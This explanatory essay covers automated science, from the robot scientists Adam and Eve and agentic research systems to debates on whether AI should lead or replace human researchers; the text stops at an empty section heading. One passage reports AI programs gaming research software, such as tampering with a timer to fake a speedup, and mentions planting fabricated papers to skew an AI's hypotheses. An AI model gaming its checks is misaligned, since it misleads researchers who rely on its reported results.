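# Will AI systems far outperform human scientists, and should automated science replace human researchers?

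## What it means to automate science

Automating science means using machines to form hypotheses, test them, interpret the results and decide what to test next. Computer programs have handled parts of this work since the 1960s. In 2009, researchers in Wales reported that a robot had completed the whole cycle on a small problem in yeast genetics. More recently, engineers have built research systems around large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Some of these systems can read papers, write and run code, and operate laboratory equipment.

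Whether AI systems will do science much better than people is a question of fact, and answering it does not settle whether they should replace human researchers, which is a question of values. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, but argue that research should stay human-led anyway. Their opening example is an oracle that correctly answers any question, for example by providing a vaccine or the structure of a protein, but never explains why the answer is right. They write that people should use the answers, but that someone would still have to choose the questions and work out what the answers mean for us, and that no one could carry on the work if the oracle disappeared.

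Ross King, the computer scientist behind the 2009 robot, holds a different combination of these beliefs. In Robohub's interview *What I’ve learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026), he says he expects machines to overtake people in science sooner or later. In April 2026, he thought AI systems were nowhere near Einstein's kind of insight, but he still wanted science automated because cheaper and faster research might help with problems such as disease and hunger. He expects people to keep doing science but no longer do the pipetting.

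### One turn of the research cycle

In the textbook account of research, a scientist starts with a question, forms a hypothesis, runs an experiment, analyzes the results and revises their beliefs, which suggests the next hypothesis. King's robot, Adam, illustrates these steps well because its builders wrote separate software for each one. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how Adam worked.

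People chose the question Adam had to answer, which was what genes encode certain enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) in yeast. Biologists knew these enzymes must be there, but nobody had found their genes. People also supplied most of the background knowledge, as a logical model of the chemical reactions in a yeast cell. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its biologists helped to build this model and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions. Adam's software then searched the model for reactions with an enzyme but no known gene.

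For each missing gene, the software looked up genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms, then searched the yeast genome for the sequences most similar to them. Every match became a hypothesis, such as "gene YER152C encodes enzyme 2.6.1.39". Logicians call this step abduction, which means inferring a possible fact from known ones.

Adam's software used the model to turn each claim about a gene into a prediction about growth that a robot could test. If the gene encodes the enzyme, adding certain nutrients should affect a yeast strain that lacks the gene differently from normal yeast. The experiment compared the two strains with and without the nutrient, in many repeats, and the software arranged the samples so that small differences could be distinguished from noise. Three robot arms moved plates of yeast between a freezer, incubators and measuring instruments. Adam could start up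 to 1,000 such experiments a day, and a typical one ran for four days. A technician only had to supply yeast strains and consumables.

The analysis began with optical measurements of each sample's cloudiness, which shows how much yeast has grown. Software turned these measurements into growth curves, extracted quantities such as the growth rate, and used statistics to test whether the difference between the strains supported the hypothesis. The result could then go back into the model for another round.

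King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes this last step, revision, as a change in probabilities under Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before the experiment, P(E | H) is the probability of the observed result if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of that result overall. Suppose two rival hypotheses start at 50% each, and slow growth has a 90% chance under one and a 10% chance under the other. If the yeast grows slowly, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 90%. If slow growth had a 90% chance under both, the same observation would have left them at 50%, and four days of robot time would not have helped distinguish them. So a machine that chooses its own experiments should look for ones where the rival hypotheses predict different results.

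Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 that had no previous evidence. Its builders checked three of Adam's conclusions by hand in the laboratory. They also searched the literature and found strong evidence for six of the other eight hypotheses, which Adam had treated as open only because its database was incomplete. The builders could use these six to test the method against known answers. *The Automation of Science* (2009) also presents a formal record of the work, of a kind few human laboratories keep, with more than 10,000 units of research arranged in a tree ten levels deep.

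Adam also got one hypothesis wrong. Tests with 11 nutrients seemed to confirm that the gene YIL033C encodes an enzyme called glutaminase. But the gene has a known role in regulating metabolism, and Sparkes and colleagues explain that this role could produce the same growth pattern. Adam's model of yeast contained no regulation of this kind, so the software could not account for the alternative. (Some evidence suggests that the gene does both jobs.) Adam could correct facts within its model, but it could not detect that a whole category of facts was missing.

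Earlier programs had automated single steps. DENDRAL, which a Stanford team began in the 1960s, worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which are measurements of the fragments a molecule breaks into. Its successor, Meta-DENDRAL, learned rules for interpreting such data. BACON, a later project that included the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon, searched tables of numbers for equations and could rediscover known laws such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion. That result was controversial. King and Zenil point out in an essay for the OECD that people had in effect cleaned up the data BACON used, while Kepler had to work with raw data. None of these programs ran its own experiments. Adam's advance was to use the results of its experiments to choose the next one, with no person in between.

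### Eve and the search for drugs

The same group's next robot, Eve, also closed the loop, this time for early drug discovery, where the usual method is to test every compound in a large collection. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, gave Eve a less wasteful procedure. Eve first tests a random part of the collection, then retests the promising compounds at several doses to weed out false alarms. Its software then fits a statistical model that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure, uses the model to pick the next 64 compounds to test, and improves the model with each batch of results. The software favours compounds with high predicted activity, but also ones whose predicted activity is very uncertain, since an untested region of chemistry may hold something better.

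To look for malaria drugs, the team replaced one of yeast's enzymes with a malaria parasite's version in one strain and the human version in another. A useful compound should slow the growth of the first strain but not the second. Using this test, Eve picked out TNP-470, a compound that other researchers had investigated as a cancer drug. Follow-up tests showed that the parasite's enzyme was 1,000 times more sensitive to it than the human one.

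Williams and colleagues used Eve's screening and retesting modes to look for new uses of known drugs. They did not use the mode in which the software learns which compounds to try for this search, so the best-known result seems to be due more to good robotics and well-designed yeast than to machine reasoning. Their evidence for the learning mode is an economic model in which choosing compounds by AI cost less than standard screening.

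Adam produced claims about what particular genes do, while Eve produced a list of compounds that work. Williams and colleagues call Eve's fitted models hypotheses, which is true in a limited sense, but a formula that predicts activity from structure need not explain why a compound kills a parasite. King says in the Robohub interview that Eve "optimises a process, rather than doing pure science", as do most of the automated laboratories that came after it.

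### Four classes of system

King's 2026 survey sorts AI systems for science into four overlapping classes.

- An AI scientific assistant helps with tasks such as literature search or data analysis, under close human direction.
- An agentic scientific system plans and carries out research on a computer over many steps. It may generate an idea, write the code to test it, analyse the results and draft a report, without ever touching the physical world.
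- A self-driving laboratory chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a set domain. Eve was the first of the type. A-Lab, a more recent one, makes inorganic materials.
- An AI scientist forms hypotheses, tests them by experiment or computation, interprets the results and revises the hypotheses, with a stated degree of autonomy. Adam is King's founding example.

The AI Scientist, a well-known program from 2024, automates machine-learning research from the first idea to a written paper and a simulated peer review. Despite its name, it is not an AI scientist on this definition, and King classes it as an agentic system. AlphaFold has made valuable predictions of the structures of more than 200 million proteins, but it is not an AI scientist either, because people gave it the problem, the data and the measure of success.

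Most of the recent excitement concerns agents. A language model by itself only produces text, so an agent needs software around the model. Developers give the model a goal and a description of the tools it may use, such as a search engine, a program that runs code or the controls of a laboratory robot. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reports that Anthropic defines agents as "models using tools in a loop". His own definition adds that the loop serves a goal.

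To make such an agent do research, developers usually break the work into stages. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists the common ones as literature review, idea generation, experiment design, coding, evaluation and report writing. Some systems give each stage to a different agent. Agent Laboratory, an example in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), has agents in the roles of PhD student, postdoc and professor, and it produces better research when a person works alongside them. Coscientist, a chemistry system, can search technical documentation, plan a synthesis and write the code that controls the robots. King notes that a wrong command to a laboratory can break equipment or endanger people, whereas a false sentence is merely undesirable. Long projects are also difficult because, according to *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era*,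 most of these pipelines lack lasting memory and reliable ways to recover from errors.

### Levels of automation

The four classes describe the kind of work a system does, but not how much of that work people still do. To grade human involvement, King and Zenil borrowed from the car industry, which rates self-driving cars from Level Zero to Level Five by how little the driver has to do. King has since revised their scale, and the two versions differ enough to need separate columns.

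| Level | King and Zenil's scale | Example | King's revised scale (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | People do everything | Most science before computers | AI does only the calculations or searches that people request |
| One | People describe the whole problem; machines process data | Finding planets in data from the Kepler space telescope | AI does one bounded task |
| Two | A machine handles one important part of the cycle | Weather forecasting, apart from building the model | AI links several tasks; people step in repeatedly |
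| Three | A machine works out models or consequences from hypotheses that people supply | Theorem provers | AI runs a closed loop within a question and a set of experiments that people define |
| Four | A machine generates and explores hypotheses; people supply the starting information | Robot scientists such as Adam | AI runs a research programme within a broad domain that people define |
| Five | A machine does the whole of science | None | AI finds important problems and invents new concepts and methods |

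The original scale is imprecise. King and Zenil mention theorem provers, programs that search for mathematical proofs, under three different levels, and they leave open whether AlphaFold 2 belongs at Level One, Two or Three. They put robot scientists at Level Four, but Adam fits the revised Level Three because people set its question and designed the kind of experiment it used. A claim that a system has "reached Level Four" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scale is meant.

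No system has yet reached Level Five. King's survey found none with the breadth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. The Nobel Turing Challenge, which King takes part in, aims for autonomous science of Nobel quality by 2050.

The levels measure how much people intervene, not how good the science is, and King wants developers to report a system's ability, its reliability and the importance of its findings separately. A Level Three system could make a major discovery while a Level Five system produced trivial or false results.

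### Weak and strong automation

A simpler distinction, between weak and strong automation, matters more for the question of values. Julian Togelius (2025), an AI researcher who objects to replacing human scientists, drew it in a blog post titled *Please, don't automate science!* Weak automation keeps people in important roles, while strong automation makes them redundant. Adam was weak automation because it could have done nothing without the biologists' question and their model of yeast. Everything up to Level Four on King's revised scale is also weak, because people still set the goals and the limits. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect research to remain weakly automated, with AI systems doing the large-scale exploration and the experiments while people frame the problems and judge the results.

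The distinction is less clear when people stay involved by choice. King observes that a very capable system may run under close supervision for reasons of safety or law. Because the supervisors have an important role, Togelius's definition would class this as weak automation, even if the system could do the science just as well without them. Strong automation could therefore become possible without anyone adopting it.

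## The case that science is too important to leave to humans alone

People who want machines to lead research usually argue from the purpose of science. Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist and the chief executive of Sony AI, made the case early in *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond* (2016). He called scientific discovery "something akin to a cottage industry" because it still depends on the intuition of individuals who are overwhelmed by their own field's data. He wanted a change in science as large as the industrial revolution, and he expected AI discoveries in medicine to save millions of lives.

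Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Progress on health, food and climate depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.
2. Human scientists cannot make them fast enough, because there is too much to read, and because of cognitive bias, narrow specialisation and career incentives.
3. Machines can lift these limits.
4. So machines should take a leading part in science.

The first three are claims of fact, but the fourth is a judgement about what people ought to do. It follows from the others only if the benefit of faster discovery outweighs any harms of machine-led science. "Too important to leave to humans" is a convenient label for this view and has no known author.

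Kitano's proposal grew into the Nobel Turing Challenge, which has a 2050 deadline. Kitano (2021), in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, wrote that the AI scientists should also choose their own topics and be able to explain their findings and why they matter. The Nobel Prize is a symbol, and Kitano wants a continuous flow of discoveries rather than a single lucky one. He would consider the challenge met in practice when the Nobel committee has to worry whether a candidate is a person. He does not claim that AI will make all the major discoveries.

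King helped start the challenge, and he and Kitano wrote a longer statement of the same view with eighteen others. *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues, 2023) suggests that new fundamental physics or biological theory may become too difficult for people to advance by themselves, and that AI may then have to be "in the driving seat of knowledge discovery". The journal version (Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues, 2026) says more mildly that AI may need "to take the lead". These statements all come from one circle of researchers, several of whom build such systems, so their agreement is not much evidence.

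### Whether the world is short of discoveries

King makes the boldest claim, that AI is "the only feasible way" to make science productive enough to tackle climate change, food insecurity, antimicrobial resistance, cancer and future pandemics. As evidence of the value of science, he says that billions of people now have better food, medical care and transport than kings once did.

In an opinion piece for the University of Cambridge, King concedes that the alternative of every country sharing its technology and resources might be enough. He sets the idea aside because he knows of no precedent for such collaboration and sees little hope of it in current geopolitics.

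That conclusion seems hasty. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox, which relied on a type of vaccine dating from the 1790s. Eradicating one disease is a much smaller job than tackling King's list, but much of the benefit came from delivering a type of vaccine doctors already had.

The problems King lists in the opinion piece also differ in how much they depend on new knowledge, so Premise 1 is true of some and only partly true of others. Bacteria evolve resistance to existing antibiotics, so doctors will need new ones however well countries share the old ones. It is harder to name a discovery that would end poverty, another problem on the list. A new drug or crop also has to reach the people who need it, so a lack of collaboration would limit the benefits of machine discoveries too.

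### What holds human scientists back

The simplest limit on human scientists is reading time. In 2016, Kitano counted more than a million new papers a year in the biomedical literature. Codon's *AI for Science*, a 2023 essay in a biotechnology newsletter, puts the figure for all of science at 2.6 million, growing by about 8% a year, a rate that doubles it every nine years. Someone who read ten papers every day would get through about 0.14% of a year's output.

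Reading faster would not solve the whole problem, because papers leave things out. Kitano's example is a sentence in a yeast paper stating that the protein Msn5 exports a complex of two other proteins from the cell nucleus. The sentence omits where the complex goes and whether every form of it behaves this way. Biologists fill such gaps from their own knowledge and may fill them differently. Kitano also blames the coarse categories doctors use to describe disease. He cites rare diseases for which patients waited decades for a diagnosis and nearly 40% of first diagnoses were wrong.

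Specialisation and shared training narrow the search further. King observes that scientists learn from similar textbooks and institutions, and so tend to prefer familiar theories and methods. In Kitano's field, systems biology, researchers build either small models with precise mechanisms or large models with little detail. To build a model that is both large and precise, someone would have to investigate almost every interaction in it. Most of those studies would not lead to a notable discovery by themselves, and Kitano doubts that any research group could keep up the effort for years.

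Career incentives also distort what scientists publish. Zenil and colleagues mention cherry-picked experiments, overstated results and the competition for grants and prestigious journals. Codon reports that in a Stanford study of 221 social science survey experiments, researchers published 62% of those with strong results but only 20% of those that found nothing. An estimated half of clinical trials never report results. King adds that checking other people's work is hard to fund, hard to publish and likely to provoke hostility, so scientists will only ever check a small fraction of the literature by hand.

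These are real problems, but "cannot" in premise 2 is too strong for some of them. No reform will let a person read 2.6 million papers, but people can change the rules that publication habits depend on. In a case Codon describes, a rule change exposed bias in drug trials without any help from AI. Most of the randomised trials in a study of drugs for cardiovascular disease showed a benefit before 2000. The US funding agency then required researchers to register their hypotheses in advance, and most later trials found no benefit.

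### Is research getting less productive?

Proving that discovery is too slow requires measuring scientific output, not just listing obstacles. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* warns that people in this debate keep switching between different meanings of "science" and "productivity". They may mean the number of papers per scientist, the rate of important discoveries, or the number of successful innovations.

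The best-known economic evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They divide the rate of progress by the effort that goes into it:

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Bloom and colleagues estimate that keeping up this pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by a factor of more than 18. For the US economy as a whole, they estimate that research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or more than 5% a year.

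Progress in chips did not slow down over this period, because companies hired more people. But the supply of researchers cannot grow like that forever. This is probably the best evidence for premise 2, and it suggests an obvious use for machines, since it is much easier to copy a program than to train a scientist. However, if the decline happened because the easy ideas have gone, machines will face the harder ones too, and part of what they add will only make up for that. The figures also concern technology and economic growth, and fundamental science may behave differently.

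In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk gave each paper a score between −1 and 1 based on later citations. A paper gets 1 if later authors cite it without citing the works it built on, as if it had made them obsolete, and −1 if they always cite it together with those works. Across 45 million papers, the average score fell by between 92% and 100% from 1945 to 2010, depending on the field. Park, Leahey and Funk link the fall to scientists' use of a narrower range of earlier work, which would fit the complaint about specialisation.

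Vincent Holst and colleagues dispute the result in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024). Many entries in the database list no references, although most of the original documents have them. Any such entry automatically scores 1 once it is cited, because the database cannot show that later papers also cite its references. Holst and colleagues attribute the reported decline to these entries becoming rarer over time, which pulled the average down. Park, Leahey and Funk have replied that a substantial decline remains when they exclude the faulty entries. Because the size of the effect is disputed, Bloom and colleagues' figures better support the case for automation.

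### What machines could change

Kitano's main idea for lifting the limits is to have AI scientists generate and test as many hypotheses as possible, whether or not they look important. Human scientists have only one career, so they pick hypotheses that seem likely to matter. Kitano argues that the broader search would find discoveries that can be reached only through a series of dull results. Suppose a treatment depends on three findings, none of them interesting alone. A scientist who judges each finding by its own promise will probably stop before the third, but a machine that tests everything will reach it.

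Scientists sometimes make discoveries by accident. Kitano tells how an intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory used far too high a concentration of a chemical and produced a thin film. Shirakawa followed this up and, with two colleagues, discovered plastics that conduct electricity, for which they won a Nobel Prize. Kitano sees the mistake as a random search outside the normal range, which a machine could carry out on purpose.

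Kitano also draws on the game of Go. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, first learned from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and became stronger than AlphaGo. He takes this as a sign that human knowledge can restrict a search as well as guide it. He admits that science differs from Go, which has a finite number of positions (around 10<sup>170</sup>), each with an exact description. In science, the number of possible hypotheses may be infinite, much of the data is unreliable, and testing a hypothesis takes time and money. He proposes starting with narrow questions, such as which molecules in a cell interact. He thinks robots could do much of the laboratory work, and cites an analysis of more than 1,600 papers which found that commercial robots could automate 86–89% of the experimental protocols.

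In one of Kitano's own examples, a robotic system found good conditions for growing retinal cells without testing all 200 million possible combinations of settings. Testing them all would take nearly 550 years at Adam's top speed of 1,000 experiments a day. The software instead used earlier results to choose which settings to try next, much as Eve's does with compounds. Testing hypotheses without regard to their promise is practical only where each test takes very little time and money. Elsewhere a machine, like a person, has to guess which hypotheses will be worthwhile.

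Machines may also inherit human biases. King points out that a model trained on the scientific literature picks up its fashions and omissions, and that a perfect imitation of the literature might never produce a scientific revolution. Zenil and colleagues hoped in 2023 that a system running its own experiments could free itself from the biases it started with. By 2026, they were more worried about models that learn from their own output, which can degrade until they produce a narrow range of answers. They fear that science could narrow in the same way. Experiments can correct false hypotheses, but good hypotheses will go untested if no system proposes them.

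Career incentives do not apply to software, but its owners have other incentives. Kitano expects AI scientists to be expensive to run, so whoever pays for them will want a return and will choose problems likely to provide one. He thinks systems used this way are less likely to make unexpected discoveries, which would remove much of the benefit of his wider search.

The case for premise 3 is strongest for routine checking. King describes a partly automated project that used two experimental teams to test published claims about breast cancer. It found significant evidence that 43 of the claims were repeatable, but evidence of reproducibility or robustness for only 22. Robots can do this tedious work at a scale that no funder would pay people to attempt. But King warns that one faulty model or dataset could introduce the same hidden error into thousands of results.

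### What a delay costs

If machines really can bring discoveries forward, waiting has a price in lives. A rough estimate needs only three numbers:

lives saved = deaths per year × share prevented × years gained

Malaria, one of the diseases Eve worked on, killed an estimated 597,000 people in 2023, according to the World Health Organization's *World Malaria Report 2024*. If AI led to a treatment that prevented half of these deaths each year, and the treatment arrived five years earlier than it would have without AI, the earlier arrival would save about 1.5 million lives (597,000 × 0.5 × 5). If the treatment prevented a tenth of the deaths and arrived one year earlier, it would save about 60,000.

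The second result is one twenty-fifth of the first, and only the death toll comes from data. The years gained are especially easy to exaggerate. If finding a compound takes three years and testing, approval and manufacture take another nine, then a machine that finds the compound instantly saves three years, however intelligent it is. To save more, it would have to speed up the later stages too.

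Even so, 60,000 lives from a single disease is a serious reason to hurry. But the same calculation applies to anything that gets a treatment to patients sooner, including more money for human laboratories and wider distribution of existing drugs. It also leaves out any harm. Kitano accepts that AI scientists could make dangerous discoveries, and King worries about systems that connect scientific reasoning directly to hazardous equipment. A complete estimate would subtract the expected deaths from such accidents and misuse, but there is no figure for these as reliable as the count of malaria deaths.

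### From "not humans alone" to "without humans"

Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that scientists should use machines, which does not justify replacing the scientists. Most of the argument's own defenders do not call for replacement. Kitano describes a hybrid in which people serve as experts and keep a commanding role, partly to prevent misuse. Zenil and colleagues thought in 2023 that teams of people and machines might prove the most productive. In one version of their plan, people set the broad direction of a field and AI runs the smaller cycles of hypothesis and experiment within it.

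Their public statements can sound more radical. In King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026), Zenil predicts systems that will do science "without a scientist in the loop". According to the same article, the researchers consider collaboration the most realistic and most desirable outcome.

The argument justifies removing humans from science only if two further claims are true. The first is that machines working alone do better than any team that includes people at every stage of research, including choosing the questions. The second is that this advantage outweighs every other reason for keeping people involved. Evidence could support or undermine the first claim, which is a prediction. The second is a value judgement, so no measurement of speed or accuracy could establish it.

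There is some evidence for the first half. King cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments comparing people, AI systems and teams of both. On average, the teams did better than people alone but significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. Where the AI was better, human involvement often reduced performance. For example, if a doctor is right 70% of the time and an AI system 90%, the pair might manage 85%, because the doctor sometimes overrules a correct answer. Zenil and colleagues also describe an experiment in which wrong suggestions from an AI system reduced experienced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms from 82% to 45.5%.

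The losses in the meta-analysis were most common in decision-making tasks, while teams were more likely to gain in open-ended creative work. Choosing a research question or inventing an experiment seems closer to creative work, so the results do not show that people would reduce performance on those tasks.

Zenil and colleagues try to put the question mathematically. They write the time a team needs as

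T(team) = T(human) + T(machine) + C

where C is the time lost to coordination, and ask when this is shorter than the time either would take alone. As written, the answer is never, unless C is negative, because the sum of three positive times is always longer than any one of them. The equation makes sense only if each side does part of the job. Suppose a project would take people 100 days and a machine 20, because the machine spends 12 days on badly framed versions of the problem. If a person can frame it properly in two days, the machine needs eight more, and coordination takes one, the team finishes in 11. It loses this advantage once the machine can frame problems as quickly as the person can. Zenil and colleagues recommend "graded autonomy", in which machines work independently where data are plentiful and the risks are low, and people keep more oversight elsewhere.

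King expects science to follow chess, where human players could for a time improve on a program's choices, but their contribution could become useless or even harmful as programs grew stronger. Yet he insists that collaboration is "not a temporary compromise on the path to complete automation". He says people are still better at, among other things, choosing important questions, noticing when a problem is badly framed and taking responsibility for the consequences, but he describes these strengths as present tendencies that may not last. If machines catch up on the first two, his case for keeping people will rest mainly on responsibility rather than scientific ability.

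Laboratories might remove people from research before anyone has settled whether they should. Kitano predicts that research institutions without AI scientists will soon be unable to compete. If human review then becomes the slowest step, a laboratory that removes it will publish before its rivals, whether or not the review was worth the delay.

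## The case that machines will far exceed the best human scientists

The prediction that machines will far exceed human scientists can mean several things. Machines could be faster, reaching in a week a result that would take people a year. They could be cheaper, or more numerous, since software can run in thousands of copies. Or their best work could be better than the best human work, in the way that general relativity is better than an average physics paper.

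A program that did a competent PhD student's work overnight for ten dollars, in as many copies as anyone wanted, would beat every human scientist on speed, cost and numbers, yet it might never produce an idea as good as natural selection. King would probably prefer a slow, expensive machine that produced one such idea every decade, because he thinks one deep explanation may be worth more than hundreds of narrow optimisations.

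Machines already far exceed human scientists in speed and quantity at some tasks. The dispute is about quality. Even the Nobel Turing Challenge's goal for 2050, discoveries at a level King describes as "comparable, and possibly superior" to the best human scientists, does not require a large margin. Anyone who predicts a large margin needs a reason to think that machines will not level off near the top of the human range.

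### From novice to champion

The usual argument is an analogy with games. King and Zenil point out that chess and Go players range from novices to grandmasters without a gap, and that programs started near the bottom of this range, improved steadily and passed the world champions. They see a similar range in science, from the simple work that robots already do, through the average scientist, to Newton, Darwin and Einstein. They argue that better hardware, software and data should move machines all the way along it. In AIhub's interview *What I’ve learned from 25 years of automated science*, King says the argument should persuade anyone who agrees that this range has no sharp cutoff.

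Chess computers took little time to pass the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov in February 1996 but lost the match by four points to two. An improved version won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. Programs kept improving after that, because nothing in the rules of chess limits play to the world champion's level.

Chess players measure such gaps with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

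expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives the stronger player about 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives about 0.99, so the weaker player can expect about one point from a hundred games. Working backwards, Deep Blue's results correspond to a rating about 120 points below Kasparov's in 1996 and about 58 points above it in 1997, although six games are far too few for a reliable estimate.

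The best chess programs are rated around 3,600 on lists based on games between programs, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The comparison is rough because the two lists use different pools of players, but a gap of about 700 rating points would give the program 98% of the points in a match.

### Science has no rating list

An Elo rating requires two players who follow the same rules and accept the result. Scientists change their methods as they go, disagree about which problems matter, and have no opponent, so it makes no sense to ask what share of games Einstein would have won against an average physicist. King and Zenil concede that there is no agreed measure of scientific progress and that even Nobel Prizes involve bias. King would judge entrants to the Nobel Turing Challenge on nine criteria, including correctness, novelty, reproducibility and whether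 the system improves people's understanding, because a single score would hide important trade-offs. A machine could be far ahead on some of these criteria and behind on others.

The lack of a score may also make it harder for machines to improve. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go by playing against itself and learning from the result of each game, which was always a clear win or loss. In much of science, feedback is slower and less clear.

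King and Zenil reply that science does have a natural goal, which is to predict the results of experiments. Developers can score a system on its predictions and train it to do better. This works well once someone has decided what to predict, but it is a poor way to find new frameworks. When Copernicus published his sun-centred system in 1543, it was not clearly more accurate than the old earth-centred one. The big gain in accuracy came decades later, when Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Until then, rewarding a program only for accuracy would have done little to favour the sun-centred system.

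Forecasting contests are a useful test of the analogy because they fall somewhere between chess and science. The questions are about real events, without the fixed rules of a game, but each one eventually gets a definite answer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a regular contest between a team of AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters, where zero means a tie and a negative score means that the bots lost. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. So machines can improve quickly outside games, at least where questions have clear answers. But they have not yet pulled ahead of the best people, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer round.

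A related doubt is that science may require a broad understanding of the world. Chess programs succeeded without one, though people once thought chess required it. In the AIhub interview, King says his instinct is that a machine that knew only physics would not be enough, because so many subjects are connected. He gives this instinct little weight because he failed to foresee how well language models would work.

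### Does it help that nature is honest?

Science should be easier than chess in one respect, because there is no opponent setting traps. King says that "nature is honest" and contrasts science with business and war, where other people may try to mislead a machine. Yeast grows the same way whoever runs the experiment, so an AI scientist does not need to guess at anyone's motives. In his opinion piece for the University of Cambridge, King also argues that a language model's false statements need not be a serious problem in science, because they can serve as hypotheses and experiments will show which are wrong.

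But an honestly reported result can still lead to a wrong conclusion. If an experiment contradicts a prediction, the hypothesis may be false, but the sample may also be contaminated or the instrument broken. King wants AI scientists to run diagnostic experiments to distinguish these possibilities. Adam made a similar mistake about glutaminase, where the measurements may have been accurate but the model of yeast was incomplete.

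Scientists also rely on what other people write, and people are not always honest. King warns that someone could plant fabricated papers to skew the hypotheses a system generates. The system itself can also produce false results. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects surprising cases of AI behaviour, warns that a program may exploit flaws in the research software because this is more efficient than doing the research. For example, a program told to make some code run faster might tamper with the timer. The honesty of nature does not prevent this, because the false result never depended on an experiment.

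Experiments are also slow, and a typical one took the robot scientist Adam four days. Nature does not try to deceive machines, as opponents in business or war would. This removes one obstacle, but human scientists have the same advantage, so it does not explain why machines should end up far ahead of them.

### A million copies

Educating one scientist takes more than twenty years. King and Zenil argue that once one robot scientist works, people could quickly build thousands or even millions. The copies would work day and night, and King expects them to exchange formal knowledge almost instantly.

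Copying obviously gives machines an advantage in numbers, but it can also improve the best result, in the same way that buying more lottery tickets improves the best prize. If each research project has a probability p of producing a major discovery, the probability that N independent projects produce at least one is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

Suppose each project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a major discovery. A person who completes 50 projects in a career has about a 0.5% chance of making one, while a group of machines that completes 100,000 projects is almost certain to. But if the machines' chance per project is zero because every copy lacks some necessary concept, more copies will not help. Copies of the same model also tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so their projects are not independent.

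Adding more systems does not always make a group better either. In Wilson's contest, the team of the ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Those were different bots rather than copies of one, but a large group of AI scientists would also have to separate its good ideas from its bad ones.

In most sciences, testing a hypothesis means running experiments. King warns that a million agents producing hypotheses could create a "verification bottleneck", because experiments need instruments, materials and time. If a thousand agents each proposed 100 hypotheses a day and a laboratory could test 1,000 a day, the backlog would grow by 99,000 every day.

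Scientists already report a mild version of this problem. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week but also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check AI output. Copying should therefore help most where results are easy to check. Mathematics is the clearest case because a computer can check a formal proof. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

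### Hypotheses that people never consider

To beat the best scientists on quality, machines would need ideas that those scientists would not have had. King gives the example of Don Swanson, who in 1986 connected research on fish oil and blood thickness with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of blood flow to the fingers and toes. The evidence was already in print, but nobody had published a paper joining the two subjects. A thousand specialties can be paired in 499,500 ways, and only a machine could search the literature on every pair.

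Machines have also found solutions that experts' habits of thought would have led them to avoid. *AI Finds A Way* describes AI systems that designed quantum optics experiments that at first seemed impossible, found more efficient algorithms for basic mathematics, and controlled fusion reactors in counterintuitive ways. Experts still had to distinguish real breakthroughs from solutions that merely exploited loopholes.

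Some subjects may be too large for one person to hold in mind. King gives the example of the cell. Even a yeast cell contains thousands of interacting genes, proteins and other molecules, and nobody could remember every dependency in a detailed model of them. In the King's College London article, Zenil suggests that AI may explore hypotheses so far from human intuition that scientists never catch up.

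This seems to be the best argument for a large margin in quality, since it gives machines an advantage that should grow as they improve. But King and Zenil admit that the areas people have explored may be the only ones relevant to human problems, in which case a wider search would find little of use. Most systems also still search within limits that people set, as Adam and Eve did. King suggests that the ability to change how a problem is represented may matter more than the ability to search. Einstein made such a change when he treated space and time as one thing. Machines that could not do this might search better than anyone and still not match the best scientists.

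### How earlier forecasts have fared

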